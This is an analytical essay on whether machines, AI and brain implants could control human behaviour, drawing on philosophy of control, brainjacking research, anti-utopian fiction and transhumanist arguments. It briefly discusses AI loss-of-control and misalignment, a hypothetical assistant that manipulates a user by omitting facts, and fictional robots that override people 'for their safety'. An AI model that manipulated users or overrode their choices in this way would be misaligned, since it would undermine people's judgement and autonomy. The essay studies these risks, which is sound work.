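# Could AI systems come to control human behaviour as people and machines are joined?

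## What would it mean for a machine to control a person?

Machine control of human behaviour would mean that computers direct what people do, once people have connected computers to their brains and bodies or handed decisions over to them. Novelists wrote about this long before the hardware existed. Bioethicists now discuss it in relation to brain implants, and AI safety researchers discuss a related worry, that people will lose control of AI systems or of their own affairs.

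Two schools of thought frame much of the argument. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human limits, for instance to live longer or remember more than anyone now can. Bioconservatism is the view that technology should heal people but not alter human nature. Members of both schools may welcome an electrode that stops a tremor but disagree about one that improves a healthy student's memory. Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017), in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, reviewed 42 articles and found a similar split. Some authors feared that people with such devices would lose what makes them human, while another hoped that the species would use the devices to overcome its limitations.

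### Devices that read the brain and devices that act on it

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Burwell and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether stimulating devices such as cochlear implants count, and they use the term only for devices that read. A reading BCI detects brain activity, classifies it and turns the result into a command, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or pick out letters. The sensors sit on the scalp, on the surface of the cortex or inside it. Deeper sensors get a cleaner signal but carry more surgical risk. Many of these systems require the user to deliberately produce a pattern of brain activity or attend to a stimulus. Passive systems record ongoing states such as arousal without any effort from the user, so whoever holds the recording learns something about the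 user that the user never chose to express.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats patients with electrical pulses from electrodes that surgeons place deep in the brain. Wires run under the skin from the electrodes to a pulse generator, usually in the chest, which holds a battery, a microprocessor, memory and a radio antenna (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*). Clinicians program the generator wirelessly, choosing which electrode contacts to use and setting the amplitude, width and frequency of the pulses. Patients can adjust the settings with a simpler device, within limits the clinician has fixed. By 2018, tens of thousands of people had received DBS for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers were trying it for depression and anorexia. The pulses can ease a movement disorder or change a patient's mood and motivation,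 depending on where the electrodes lie and how they fire.

In fixed stimulation, the generator delivers pulses at the same settings, whatever the brain is doing, until someone changes them. In closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulation, the device records a signal from the body and software adjusts the pulses in response. The difference is roughly that between a heater on a timer and one with a thermostat.

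### Causing, influencing and controlling

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984) by saying that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants.

On this definition, A must want something of B, or at least have internal states that function like wants. The word "normal" limits the requirement to what B can ordinarily do, so a pilot can control a drone without being able to make it swim, and somebody could control a person without being able to make her run a mile in a minute. "Whichever" means that A must be able to bring about more than one outcome. "Can" makes control a power, which A may leave unused. A controller who likes what a person is already doing might not intervene for years, so a lack of intervention is weak evidence that nobody has control.

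Controlling something is different from causing it. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates this by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its flight but cannot correct it after letting go. A drone pilot can correct the drone's flight, which Dennett notes requires feedback about what each push of the joystick has done. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide such a loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. They add that the controlling system needs what cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, calls "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances get in the way of its goal.

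Control requires much more than influence. Let S be the set of things a person might normally do in some situation. An agent A has influence over the person if A's actions change the probability of at least one member of S. A has control if, for every member s of S, the probability that the person does s when A is aiming at s is close to one. Raising the chance of a single action from 20 to 60 per cent is a large influence but falls far short of control. A may be able to bring about more or fewer of the actions in S, and do so more or less reliably, so control can be partial or limited to one part of a person's life.

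An electrical pulse that jerks a thumb is a very reliable form of control but a very narrow one, because the sender can produce only that movement. Lowering someone's mood affects more of the mind but doesn't select an action, since a gloomy person may pick a quarrel, go to bed or telephone a sister. A change of mood can even increase a person's self-control. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* discusses Lucien, whose gloom someone else reduces. The gloom may have been keeping him from thoughts and actions that are now open to him, in which case he has more control over himself overall. So if the interference wrongs Lucien, it is doubtful that loss of control explains why.

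In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) take seriously the threat from technologies that bypass a person's reasoning in ways that reliably leave the person alienated from his or her own mental states. They argue that a controlled person cannot have lost complete command of his or her own mind, because nobody has that. Thoughts mostly arise unbidden, and to will a particular thought one would already need to know its content. Nor can the person have lost freedom from other people's influence, since conversation, books and upbringing influence people all the time.

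A signal can bypass a person's eyes and ears without bypassing their reasoning. Zohny and colleagues mention experiments in which one person sent another the words "hola" and "ciao" in code. Magnetic stimulation of the receiver's visual cortex made the receiver see small flashes of light, and the receiver could decode the message and consider it like any other. A device that installed a belief directly would bypass reasoning too, because the person would have no message to consider.

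Manipulation here means influence that bypasses a person's judgement. It can be done with a lie or a well-timed omission and needs no implant. Coercion, by contrast, works through judgement. The victim of a robbery understands the threat and has good reason to hand over the wallet. Pugh and colleagues cite Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose account of autonomy is influential in bioethics, for the view that an autonomous decision must be free of "controlling influences" such as coercion, manipulation and deception. This use of "controlling" is looser than Dennett's, because a threat or a lie may determine one action without letting the person who uses it choose the victim's other actions.

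People also resist threats. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, recalls Henry David Thoreau, who spent a night in jail over an unpaid poll tax and concluded that the state could confront his body but not his opinions. Lavazza fears that brain-reading devices would open up this "private repository" of thought, and that a person without that privacy could end in complete subjection to others. Dennett likewise holds that people who do not want to become puppets need to keep their thinking private. Reading matters because control through a feedback loop depends on sensing, and a brain-reading device could detect what a manipulator otherwise has to guess. The manipulator would still need some means of intervention, so "complete subjection" does not follow from reading alone.

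### Who or what would be the controller

The literature often does not distinguish between three controllers: a human who uses a machine, a machine that pursues a goal someone gave it, and a machine that pursues a goal nobody chose.

In brainjacking, the unauthorised control of another person's electronic brain implant, the controller is a human who uses the implant as a tool. Likewise, when a government steers its citizens through the software on their phones, the government is the controller, however sophisticated the software is.

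A closed-loop stimulator, by contrast, can act with no human watching. Its designers give it a target, such as keeping a brain signal below a certain level, and it adjusts its pulses to meet that target. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, points out that a researcher may call the target of a feedback device its "goal" although ordinary causes explain everything the device does. Winning separates controllers that follow a fixed relation between input and output from open-ended ones, which can select whatever intervention suits the purpose, and select it for that reason. A stimulator with a fixed rule does only what the rule provides for, but a system told to keep staff from resigning, and left to choose how, might arrive at methods that its owner never considered and no person chose.

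A machine might also pursue a goal that no one gave it, for example because its training rewarded something slightly different from what the developers intended. AI safety researchers call this misalignment. Chin and colleagues list it among the usual categories of AI risk, along with misuse, which covers cases where a human is the controller, and structural risk, which arises from interactions among many people and systems.

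With structural risk, there may be no controller. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, enough disruption can make people lose control without any machine gaining it. Dennett's definition requires both a controller and something controlled, so a person whose plans keep failing because of badly behaved software is under nobody's control, even though they have lost something serious.

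Much of the ethical writing on BCIs starts from the narrower question of whether the device or the person originates an action. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* observes that many of the issues come down to this question. Even if the device originated the action, we would still need to ask whose goal it was serving. For instance, a demonstration that a stranger can reprogram an implant is evidence about what hackers can do, but not that software would ever do the same for its own purposes.

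### Four routes to one decision

A controller of any of these kinds would have four main ways to influence a person: stimulating the brain or muscles, filtering what the person perceives, advising or persuading them, and making them dependent. An invented case shows how these differ. Ines, a bookkeeper, is deciding whether to leave her job, and her employer wants her to stay.

Suppose first that the employer can stimulate Ines's body. Electrodes on her forearm could press her finger onto the key that deletes her letter of resignation. The employer would control that keystroke, but Ines would still want to leave and could write the letter again in the morning. If she has a brain implant and the employer gets into its settings, it could influence her by lowering her mood, but the effect on her decision would be hard to predict. She might become too listless to leave, or so miserable at work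 that she leaves at once. Pugh and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, still hypothetical, that an attacker could use reinforcement learning to "train" a patient to engage in certain behaviours. Giving Ines a pleasant sensation whenever she opens the staff newsletter, and unease whenever she looks at vacancies, would be manipulation, whether or not she noticed it (people can be wrong about whether they caused their own actions). It would become control over this decision if the employer could follow which way she was leaning, adjust the stimulation until she settled on staying, and could have used the same means to make her leave.

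Ines's employer could also manipulate her without electrodes, by filtering what she sees on her phone. Software drops the advertisements for other jobs and puts reports of redundancies at the top. Ines may reason faultlessly, but from information that someone else has selected. This manipulation is fragile, because one call from a former colleague with news of an opening can undo weeks of it. To control her, the employer would have to detect the call and have a response ready, and do the same for every other disturbance, including what she remembers. This is the requirement of requisite variety, which a feed on one phone does not meet. A filter over everything she saw and heard, revised as she reacted, might come close.

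Ines also asks an assistant for advice. If it describes the pay, the pension and the commute fairly, it engages her judgement, so it cannot get her to stay when the facts favour leaving and she thinks clearly. A manipulative assistant could, by leaving out the pension or playing on her fear of debt. Suppose this raises the chance that she stays from 50 to 70 per cent. Among a thousand bookkeepers in her position, 200 more would stay, which any employer would notice, but Ines herself might still leave. Advice becomes control when she would do whatever the assistant recommended, whether that was to stay or to leave. This could happen because the assistant is brilliantly persuasive, or simply because she has stopped checking its advice.

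Dependence can produce that habit, and it has other effects. MacKellar, in *Cyberneuroethics*, expects that people who benefit from a neural interface will face pressure to keep using it to maintain their performance, and that a free choice may become a social expectation. Suppose Ines relies on a memory aid that holds all she knows about her clients. If the company that makes it fails, she can no longer do her work, but nobody has gained power over her. If the aid belongs to her employer and stops working the day she resigns, the employer has power over her, and threatening to withdraw the aid is coercion. Whether that power amounts to control depends on what else the employer can use it to get. It might be enough to make her stay and work Sundays. But she could still resign, at great loss to herself, and the threat would not make her think well of the firm.

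An employer who could get either answer from Ines at will would still control only one decision. Controlling Ines would mean having the same power over the rest of what she might normally do. If one party held several of the routes, each could widen the range of the others. For example, an implant that reads her mood would show which arguments were working on her, and an assistant that answers her telephone could keep the former colleague from getting through.

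## How has anti-utopian fiction imagined machines directing people?

Anti-utopian fiction describes societies whose rulers or designers promise a perfect life, and shows what people lose by living it. By the middle of the twentieth century, writers had imagined people who could not survive without machines, surgeons who operated on people to make them obedient, and robots that protected people from every danger. Later writers added brain implants and software that gives orders through a headset. The stories differ in who is in charge, and in some nobody is.

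### Dependence

The idea that machines might come to rule people by becoming necessary to them is at least as old as Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. In a later preface, Butler traced the book to an article, "Darwin among the Machines", that appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. The chapters titled "The Book of the Machines" reproduce an Erewhonian professor's treatise, which persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machinery. The professor applies the theory of natural selection to engines. He argues that engines cannot feed or reproduce themselves, but people fuel, repair and improve them because people with better machines outcompete people with worse ones. Each generation therefore has a reason to build more machines and is less able to live without them. He reckons that people who lost all their machines,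 and the knowledge of how to make more, would be extinct in six weeks.

The professor describes machines as future masters, but his argument relies entirely on competition between people and doesn't require the machines to want anything. Most of the people who tend the engines do not object, since they earn their living that way. Butler also recalled writing a second article that treated machines "from a different point of view", and in the novel a rival Erewhonian writer says that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body. A spade makes its owner more capable, and the owner can put it down, whereas the professor worries about machines that people can no longer do without.

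In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a society where everyone lives underground in identical hexagonal rooms and presses buttons for food, baths, music and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, knows several thousand people but goes for months without meeting anyone face to face. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and begs her to visit, because he wants to see her "not through the Machine".

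A Central Committee has a good deal of power over people like Kuno, but it doesn't direct the Machine. It publishes the Book of the Machine, which tells people which button to press in any situation. It refuses Kuno permission to become a father and threatens him with "Homelessness", which means expulsion into the outer air and death. All infants are examined, and the strong ones are destroyed because they would be unhappy in the rooms. Yet Forster's narrator says that the Committee announced the great changes of the age without causing them. Each worker understands his own part of the Machine, but nobody understands the whole, and when the beds stop arriving, one committee refers the complaints to another. This is close to structural risk, where people lose control but nobody gains it.

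Kuno objects. He trains his muscles by pacing railway platforms, climbs out through an old ventilation shaft and reaches the surface, where the long white "worms" of the Mending Apparatus seize him and drag him back. Vashti is shocked that he found "a way of his own", since anyone could go outside legally with a permit. She has adapted to the Machine so thoroughly that it hardly needs to restrain her. When faint sighs begin to spoil her favourite symphonies, she complains without success and eventually hears them as part of the melody. Her neighbours likewise get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. The critic March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the story as partly about a diminishing capacity to visualise and share an alternative reality, which describes Vashti well. When the authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, few mind, because few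 had wanted to go.

The threat of Homelessness also depends on what people believe. Airship passengers pull down the blinds over the Himalayas, and a celebrated lecturer tells his audience to avoid first-hand ideas and prefer tenth-hand ones. Vashti is certain that only ferns and a little grass live on the surface, since no airship or lecturer has reported anything else. Kuno says he saw a woman there. Later, as he and Vashti die in the ruined city, he says he has spoken to the Homeless and that they are hiding until the Machine's civilisation ends. If he is right, exile was sometimes survivable, and the Committee's worst threat was weaker than people underground believed. Forster combines dependence with filtering, since people need the artificial air and have stopped looking for evidence that they could manage without it.

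### Surgery on the will

Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote the novel *We* in 1920–21. Gregory Zilboorg's English translation appeared in 1924, but the book was not published in the Soviet Union until 1988, according to the publisher Standard Ebooks. The citizens of its United State have numbers instead of names and live by calculation. The narrator, D-503, is helping to build a spaceship and has fallen in love with I-330, a woman plotting against the state.

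In *Record Thirty-One* the State Journal announces that scientists have found the centre of "fancy", or imagination, in the lower part of the frontal lobe, and that three doses of X-rays will remove it. The newspaper presents this as good news for sick people. It explains that engines run without sighing or smiling dreamily, and that citizens will now be as perfect as engines. D-503 is overjoyed, because the day before he had been ready to betray the state or kill himself. He finds a group of people pressing their foreheads against the glass wall of an operating room and asks what they are waiting for. When one of them asks him the same thing, he replies that he must see I-330 first. She points out that the operation will cure him of her, and he realises he does not want to be cured.

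In Record Forty, the last of the book, officials round up D-503 and everyone else who lacks a certificate of treatment, tie them to tables and treat them by force. The next day D-503 tells the ruler, the Well-Doer, all he knows about the rebels, and can't understand why informing on I-330 had ever seemed hard. That evening he watches executioners pump the air from a glass bell three times with her inside it. She says nothing, and he notices mainly how pretty she looks.

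A human government is clearly in control, and the X-ray machine is its tool. The operation does not tell D-503 what to do. In Dennett's contrast between a thrown stone and a drone, it resembles the stone, because it acts on him once and the state then steers him by the means it already had, which are timetables, orders and police. Zamyatin's method is easier to imagine than one that installs loyalty, because his surgeons need only remove whatever made people resist. Since the operation does not tie people's obedience to the Well-Doer, a rival who captured the newspaper and the police might inherit the same compliant citizens.

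D-503's consent does not help us judge the operation. He welcomes it when he thinks it will rescue him from guilt, refuses it when he understands what he would lose, and is delighted with it afterwards. Because the surgery causes that delight, his delight is not evidence that he would have agreed.

### Protection that forbids risk

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding*, July 1947), Underhill sells simple household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. A shop for a superior kind, the humanoids, opens nearby with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" in its window. According to Wikiwand's article on the story, the humanoids offer their services free of charge, replace the town's police officers and bank tellers, and put Underhill out of business. The story has no tyrant or police state. The reviewer at Schlock Value observes that no money seems to be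 involved and that the story's genius lies in making the robots extremely helpful instead of evil.

The humanoids interpret harm so broadly that they take over driving, cooking and anything involving a sharp edge, and they treat persistent unhappiness as a medical problem. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented them on another planet to end war. He tries and fails to destroy the machinery that coordinates them, and they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and no longer hostile to them. Underhill has seen what happens to people who complain, so he assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. He then sits with his hands folded, a gesture that Galaxy Press associates with obedience and submission.

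Here the controllers are machines, the humanoids, whose goal came from a person. Their motto is to obey people and guard them from harm, and these two aims conflict whenever someone gives a dangerous order. The humanoids put safety first, which Sledge did not foresee and can't reverse. They mostly control people by taking away their options. They don't choose what Underhill does, but they leave him with hardly anything he is allowed to do. Sledge's operation shows that they could go further with anyone, so they have more power than their daily use of it suggests.

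Underhill objects throughout, but by the end he has learned to hide his objections. If a survey asked the inhabitants of Two Rivers whether they were content, nearly all would say yes.

### Implants

In Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons implant electrodes in the brain of Harry Benson, a computer scientist with a form of epilepsy that makes him violent. The electrodes are connected to a small computer, which detects the beginning of a seizure and stops it with a pulse. The pulse is pleasurable, so Benson's brain learns to start seizures to receive it. The seizures come closer together until the stimulation is almost continuous, and he loses control of himself and kills. When Crichton wrote the novel, researchers had already let animals and a few patients stimulate their own brains.

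Nobody in the novel tries to direct Benson's behaviour beyond stopping his attacks. The computer follows a fixed rule, and the learning happens in his brain. If anything, his brain is manipulating the device, though Benson is unaware of this and has no say in it. He agreed to the surgery despite a fixed belief that machines were taking over the world. His psychiatrist, Janet Ross, objects, but her colleagues go ahead because they want to be the first to do the operation. The hospital has authority over Benson at the start but has lost control of him by the middle of the book.

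In M. T. Anderson's novel *Feed* (2002), most American teenagers have an implant that connects them to a commercial network. It brings them messages, entertainment and constant advertisements, and it uses what they look at and how they feel to work out what they want to buy. Titus, the narrator, finds this convenient. His girlfriend Violet resists by pretending to be interested in random products, so that companies cannot build a profile of her. When her implant begins to fail and damages her health, the company that runs the network declines to help with the repair because her odd shopping history makes her a poor investment.

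The companies in *Feed* influence what Titus buys, and with millions of customers they don't need to control him. But they have power over Violet when she needs her implant repaired, because she depends on it. Her attempt to avoid their influence leaves her exposed to that power.

In "Common People", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a company gains some control over a woman's consciousness and speech. Amanda, a schoolteacher, has a brain tumour. A start-up named Rivermind offers to replace the damaged tissue and supply the missing brain function from its servers. The surgery is free, but the service has a monthly fee. The company soon introduces more expensive plans, and on the basic one Amanda loses consciousness outside the coverage area. She also begins to recite advertisements mid-conversation without knowing it. Her husband Mike humiliates himself for strangers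 online to pay for an upgrade.

The advertisements come closest to remote control in these implant stories, because the company chooses the words and Amanda speaks them. But they control only a few sentences, while the subscription has much more influence over the couple's lives, including where they go, how much they work and what Mike will put up with. This is ordinary coercion, because Amanda will die if they stop paying. Both of them object but neither can cancel, and in the end Amanda asks Mike to let her die.

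### Spoken instructions

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a robotic takeover begins in a burger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. The chain, Burger-G, has uneven service, so it orders software to replace the managers and tell the staff what to do. Signals from cash registers and customers' call buttons show what needs doing. The software then speaks to each employee through a headset and assigns one task at a time, from making a sandwich to scrubbing a toilet. The shops become clean and reliable. By 2012 in the story, the chain has cut more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers and is saving nearly $100 million a year. The system then spreads to shops, airports, hospitals and building sites. A friend of the narrator's, who works in a giant store, is stunned to find that once the headset is on, it makes no difference whether someone is a hard worker or a slacker.

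This is a complete feedback loop, with the employees as the part that acts. They hear and understand every instruction, so nothing bypasses their reasoning, and they comply because they need the wages. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited encyclopedia, the systems, and presumably their owners, come to control most of the job market and can blacklist people, so a worker who takes off the headset may not find another job. The control covers anything a restaurant might want done, which is much more than an electrode moving a thumb, but it lasts only for the shift. Employers now use software to allocate and time work in similar ways, though *Manna* takes the idea to an extreme. In Brain's plausible account, the public is slow to object because people expected robots to look like the ones in films, and this was a program running on a PC.

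The workers eventually lose their jobs to robots and end up in bleak public housing. The second half of the book moves to the Australia Project, a society Brain presents as close to heaven, where robots supply everything and no resident owns more than any other. Residents have an implant, Vertebrane, which they use to talk to one another, order goods and visit virtual worlds. Half of them live almost entirely in those worlds and let Vertebrane wash, feed and exercise their bodies. Researchers are working on a way to keep these residents' brains on racks, with each taking up 2.5 litres.

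The narrator asks his guide, Linda, what would stop somebody taking over the system and "turning us into an army of zombies". Linda, who says she is no engineer, answers that Vertebrane learns as a human mind does, considers each thing it learns, has a stricter moral code than most people, and never blindly executes a program, so nobody could upload a command that made people cut off their arms. But a system that judges instructions by its own moral code and can already move its users' bodies could control them itself, without anyone taking it over. According to TV Tropes, the implant also prevents residents from harming others. Nobody the narrator meets is bothered by this. He ends the book contentedly growing vegetables in a copy of colonial Williamsburg, often leaving Vertebrane idle for days.

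Vertebrane and the implant in *Feed* do many of the same things, including shopping. Marshall Brain's version is pleasant because nobody has a reason to steer its users. The robots make no profit, whichever clothes people choose, so there is no advertising. Readers may doubt that such a society would last, but the comparison is useful because it suggests that the danger comes much more from who owns the device than from its electronics.

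### Control as a service

In most of these stories, the machine is offered as a service. Zamyatin's state offers a cure, the humanoids come on free trial, Burger-G promises clean toilets, and Rivermind saves a dying woman. Writers use this premise for its irony, but also because people who want a service will themselves install the equipment that a feedback loop needs. Once they have arranged their lives around the service, the provider can raise the price or threaten to withdraw it. In *We*, the government gives up persuasion and uses ropes within days, which suggests that Zamyatin did not expect everyone to accept the offer.

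Sometimes one person enjoys the service while another loses their freedom to provide it. Burger-G's customers get accurate orders while its staff wear the headsets. This division helps to explain why so few characters protest, and it is easy to miss in stories about a single patient.

Human institutions hold the power in *We*, *Feed*, "Common People" and the first half of *Manna*. In *The Machine Stops*, a committee has power over people but not over the Machine. *Erewhon* and *The Terminal Man* have no successful controller. Of these writers, only Williamson wrote about machines that take control and keep it, and even his humanoids are following a man's instruction. The warning that machines will want to rule therefore comes from a minority of this tradition.

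Almost every story also has a character who resists, such as Kuno, I-330, Underhill or Violet. A plot needs conflict, which would be hard to sustain if everyone adapted as Vashti does, so these characters are not evidence that a real population would include someone like Kuno.

### Whether stories are evidence

That mistake is called generalization from fictional evidence. LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing, defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected to write fiction, and dates his first use of the phrase to a 2003 talk. A summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted there adds that such statements are not at all representative of the real world. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people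 first respond by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Invention and selection cause different problems. Zamyatin invented the centre of fancy, so we can learn nothing about frontal lobes from the success of his X-rays. Selection is subtler, since it would distort the picture even if each story were possible. No famous film is about a patient whose implant helps somewhat, has tiresome side effects and is removed after nine years. Authors also have to settle on one course of events, where a forecaster could give odds for several. If a plot needs six independent developments, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all six is about 12 per cent. A vivid telling makes the chain feel more likely than that, because the reader has, in a sense, already seen it happen.

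Readers also select which stories last, rediscovering old ones that match their own time and leaving the others out of print. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* recounts that critics mostly ignored *The Machine Stops* for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly, whereas it now seems unsettlingly like the present. To judge whether anti-utopian writers are good forecasters, someone would have to count the misses too, including Forster's. He foresaw something like the video call, but he was wrong to imagine airships leaving empty because nobody travelled any more.

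Defenders of fiction can accept all of this and reply that the stories were never forecasts. A thought experiment does not have to be probable. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a machine whose only goal is to protect people could not oppress them, and "With Folded Hands" supplies one, however improbable its plot. Some literary scholarship supports this reading. Julia Vaingurt (2012), in an essay quoted on Monoskop's page on *Yevgeny Zamyatin*, describes the machines in *We* as "great vehicles for reflection" and places the novel among works that responded to technology with an urge to explore it instead of exploiting it. This is a good defence of Zamyatin, but anyone who makes it also concedes Yudkowsky's main point, because a book that prompts reflection about machines isn't evidence of how often they will do what it describes.

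Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, notes that science fiction tends towards a kind of dialogue, in which stories comment on earlier stories by other authors. Isaac Asimov's robots already had a rule against letting humans come to harm when Williamson asked what such a rule would forbid. Brain does something similar within a single book, by giving advanced machines to two societies with different owners. Such comparisons are a little like varying one condition at a time, and they can expose a bad inference but not an error that all the authors share. Most of them assume, for example, that the technology works well enough to be worth fearing, and dialogue between novelists wouldn't reveal that an electrode does something different from what they imagined.

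The stories are therefore more useful on motives and institutions than on mechanisms. A reader can compare Rivermind with real companies that raise the price once their customers can't leave, and can ask of any protective machine who decides what counts as harm. A planner might otherwise forget these questions, but can't learn from the stories how often the answers will be bad. A reader of *The Terminal Man* can't check in the same way whether a brain would learn to start seizures to get a pleasant pulse of electrical stimulation, because that depends on how real brains respond, and Crichton could make up the response.

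## What do transhumanists and their critics say about merging with machines?

Some transhumanists recommend brain implants as protection against AI systems, which they expect to become far more capable than people. They argue that people who connect their brains to computers will be able to keep up and so remain in charge. Their critics include philosophers who think that merging would damage human equality or kill the person who merges. Other transhumanists also object, because they fear what competition would do to people.

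### The case for merging

The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), Musk reasons that continuous progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. He has said that the main obstacle is the speed of the connection, especially from brain to machine, since people type much more slowly than they read. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, he suggested that a fast interface might help solve the problem of controlling AI.

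In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will add machine intelligence to their own until the non-biological part of their thinking far exceeds the biological part. He regards the result as a continuation of humanity, so on his view people would have no separate machines to lose control to.

Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, experimented on himself. In 1998 a doctor put a radio tag in his arm that let him open doors and switch on lights. Surgeons later implanted an array of tiny electrodes in a nerve in his arm, although he had no medical need for it. He used it to drive a wheelchair, sense distances by ultrasound and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system. He discussed the ethics of such links in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003). In *Transhumanism* (2016), he complains that speech is a slow, mechanical way to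 send a complex signal from one brain to another, and says that an implant could give its user the advantages of machine intelligence. His book *I, Cyborg*, quoted in Otto's *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, describes the world he entered as most likely "the next evolutionary step for humankind".

The three men differ in emphasis, but we can put together an argument from what they say:

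1. AI systems will outperform unaided people at most of the work that matters.
2. People who fall behind AI systems will lose control of their own affairs.
3. What mainly holds people back is the slow connection between brains and computers.
4. A fast connection would give people more power over machines than it gave machines, or their owners, over people.
5. In the combined system, the person would still make the decisions.

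If all five claims are true, connecting brains to computers would preserve human control. Musk comes closest to drawing that conclusion. Warwick agrees that the current connection is too slow, but doubts that a person with a networked brain would remain autonomous.

### Would unaided people lose control?

Erler and Müller point out that a collection of narrow systems, each far better than people in one field, could threaten the relevance of many occupations. The first premise therefore doesn't require a machine that is better than people at everything. They expect the risk of human obsolescence to strengthen the case for a real fusion of people and machines, though they say the technical obstacles are large.

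A machine can be better than people at something without controlling them. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but gained no power over him. To lose control of their affairs, people would also have to lose whatever lets them refuse, such as their income, their votes or their ownership of the machines. Replacing a keyboard with a faster link to a computer, such as a Neuralink implant, doesn't restore any of these.

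Warwick gives a different reason to fear being left behind. He asks whether transhumans will regard ordinary humans as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees. On this view, people need protection from other people who have merged, and each person who merges for safety increases the danger to those who haven't. Warwick writes that he would be happy with the situation as long as he was a transhuman himself, but that those who wish to remain human may not be. The danger is a reason for an individual to merge if others are merging, though it may also be a reason for people collectively not to start.

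The claim about the slow connection is also weaker than it looks. Suppose Ines, the bookkeeper from the earlier example, needs ten minutes to read and think about a contract and one minute to type her reply. An implant that sent the reply instantly would save her one minute in eleven. An AI system that dealt with the same contract in a second would still be about 600 times faster. To close that gap, the implant would have to speed up her understanding, so it would have to send signals into her brain as well as out of it.

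In *Cyborgs-R-Us*, a 2004 philosophy paper, Levy argues that merging with machines justifies neither fear nor excitement. He says people are already cyborgs because their great cognitive abilities depend as much on the changes they have made to the world as on their brains. Musk has also said that people with phones are already cyborgs, but he concludes that they need a faster connection. Levy concludes that there is little need to build tools into the body, because the useful ones, including links to the internet, could equally be carried or worn. His argument is weaker for paralysed people who can't use a worn device, but the merger argument is about healthy people.

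### Does a faster link out of the brain also mean a faster link in?

Engineers could build an implant that recorded brain signals and sent them out very quickly but couldn't stimulate the brain. An increase in data sent from brain to machine therefore doesn't guarantee an increase in the other direction.

Critics of merging with machines sometimes draw conclusions too quickly. In *Remote Controlled Individuals?*, Cernat, Borțun and Matei begin with an experiment in which a monkey with a Neuralink implant interacts directly with a computer. They ask who controls the computer, since they think it "plausible to assume" that communication could run both ways. But they describe Neuralink's goal as identifying brain activity, such as that behind a wish to move an object on a screen, and translating it into commands. The experiment shows that a brain can operate a computer, but not whether a computer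 could control a monkey's behaviour.

A link that only read the brain would not give the advocates what they want. Kurzweil wants some of a person's thinking to happen in machines, so the person has to receive the results. Warwick wants new senses, which have to send signals into the nervous system. His own implant already worked in both directions. It used his nerve signals to move a robotic hand in another country, and signals from the robot's fingertips came back as stimulation that let him sense how hard it was gripping. Erler and Müller describe two-way BCIs as still at the research and development stage. A device can speed up output from the brain without speeding up input, but a product that let people keep up with AI would probably need to do both.

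The amount of data a link delivers is a poor measure of its danger. A link could deliver a large number of messages that the user considers and accepts or rejects, much as the receiver of the coded flashes could consider the word "hola". Another link could deliver a single weak signal that made every proposal from one company seem attractive, which would be far more manipulative despite carrying far less information.

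A device that only reads still matters, because it could show when Ines was tired or frightened, and her phone could deliver an offer at that moment.

Erler and Müller argue that the risk from hacking depends on the kind of device. An intruder who gets into a device that reads brain activity could steal brain data or take control of the machine the user is steering, such as a wheelchair. With a two-way device, the intruder could also control the input to the user's brain. Warwick, who had himself wired up for research, makes a similar comparison. He writes that a person who wears glasses with a computer in them remains autonomous, but someone whose nervous system is linked to a networked computer allows their autonomy "to be compromised". He also asks whether it is morally acceptable for transhumans to become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network".

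The owner of the network may matter more than any intruder. Cernat and colleagues imagine companies that compete for access to people's consciousness and sell those people's decisions to the highest bidder, but they offer no evidence that an implant could deliver a decision to a buyer. Their case about motives is stronger, and they support it by citing people who built today's technology. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, said that technology companies never set out to make their products addictive. The companies were responding to the incentives of an advertising economy and trying out ways to hold people's attention. If the same incentives applied to implants, companies could gain a great deal of influence over users without anyone planning it.

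Whether a fast link gives people more power than it takes away therefore depends on what the link can do to the brain and who can change its software, neither of which the merger argument covers.

### Would the slower partner still decide?

Slow things can control faster ones. A rider is slower than a horse, and a minister who reads three pages a night can direct a department that writes three thousand. This works because the horse and the department respond to instructions, and because the rider and the minister can find out roughly what has been happening and stop it.

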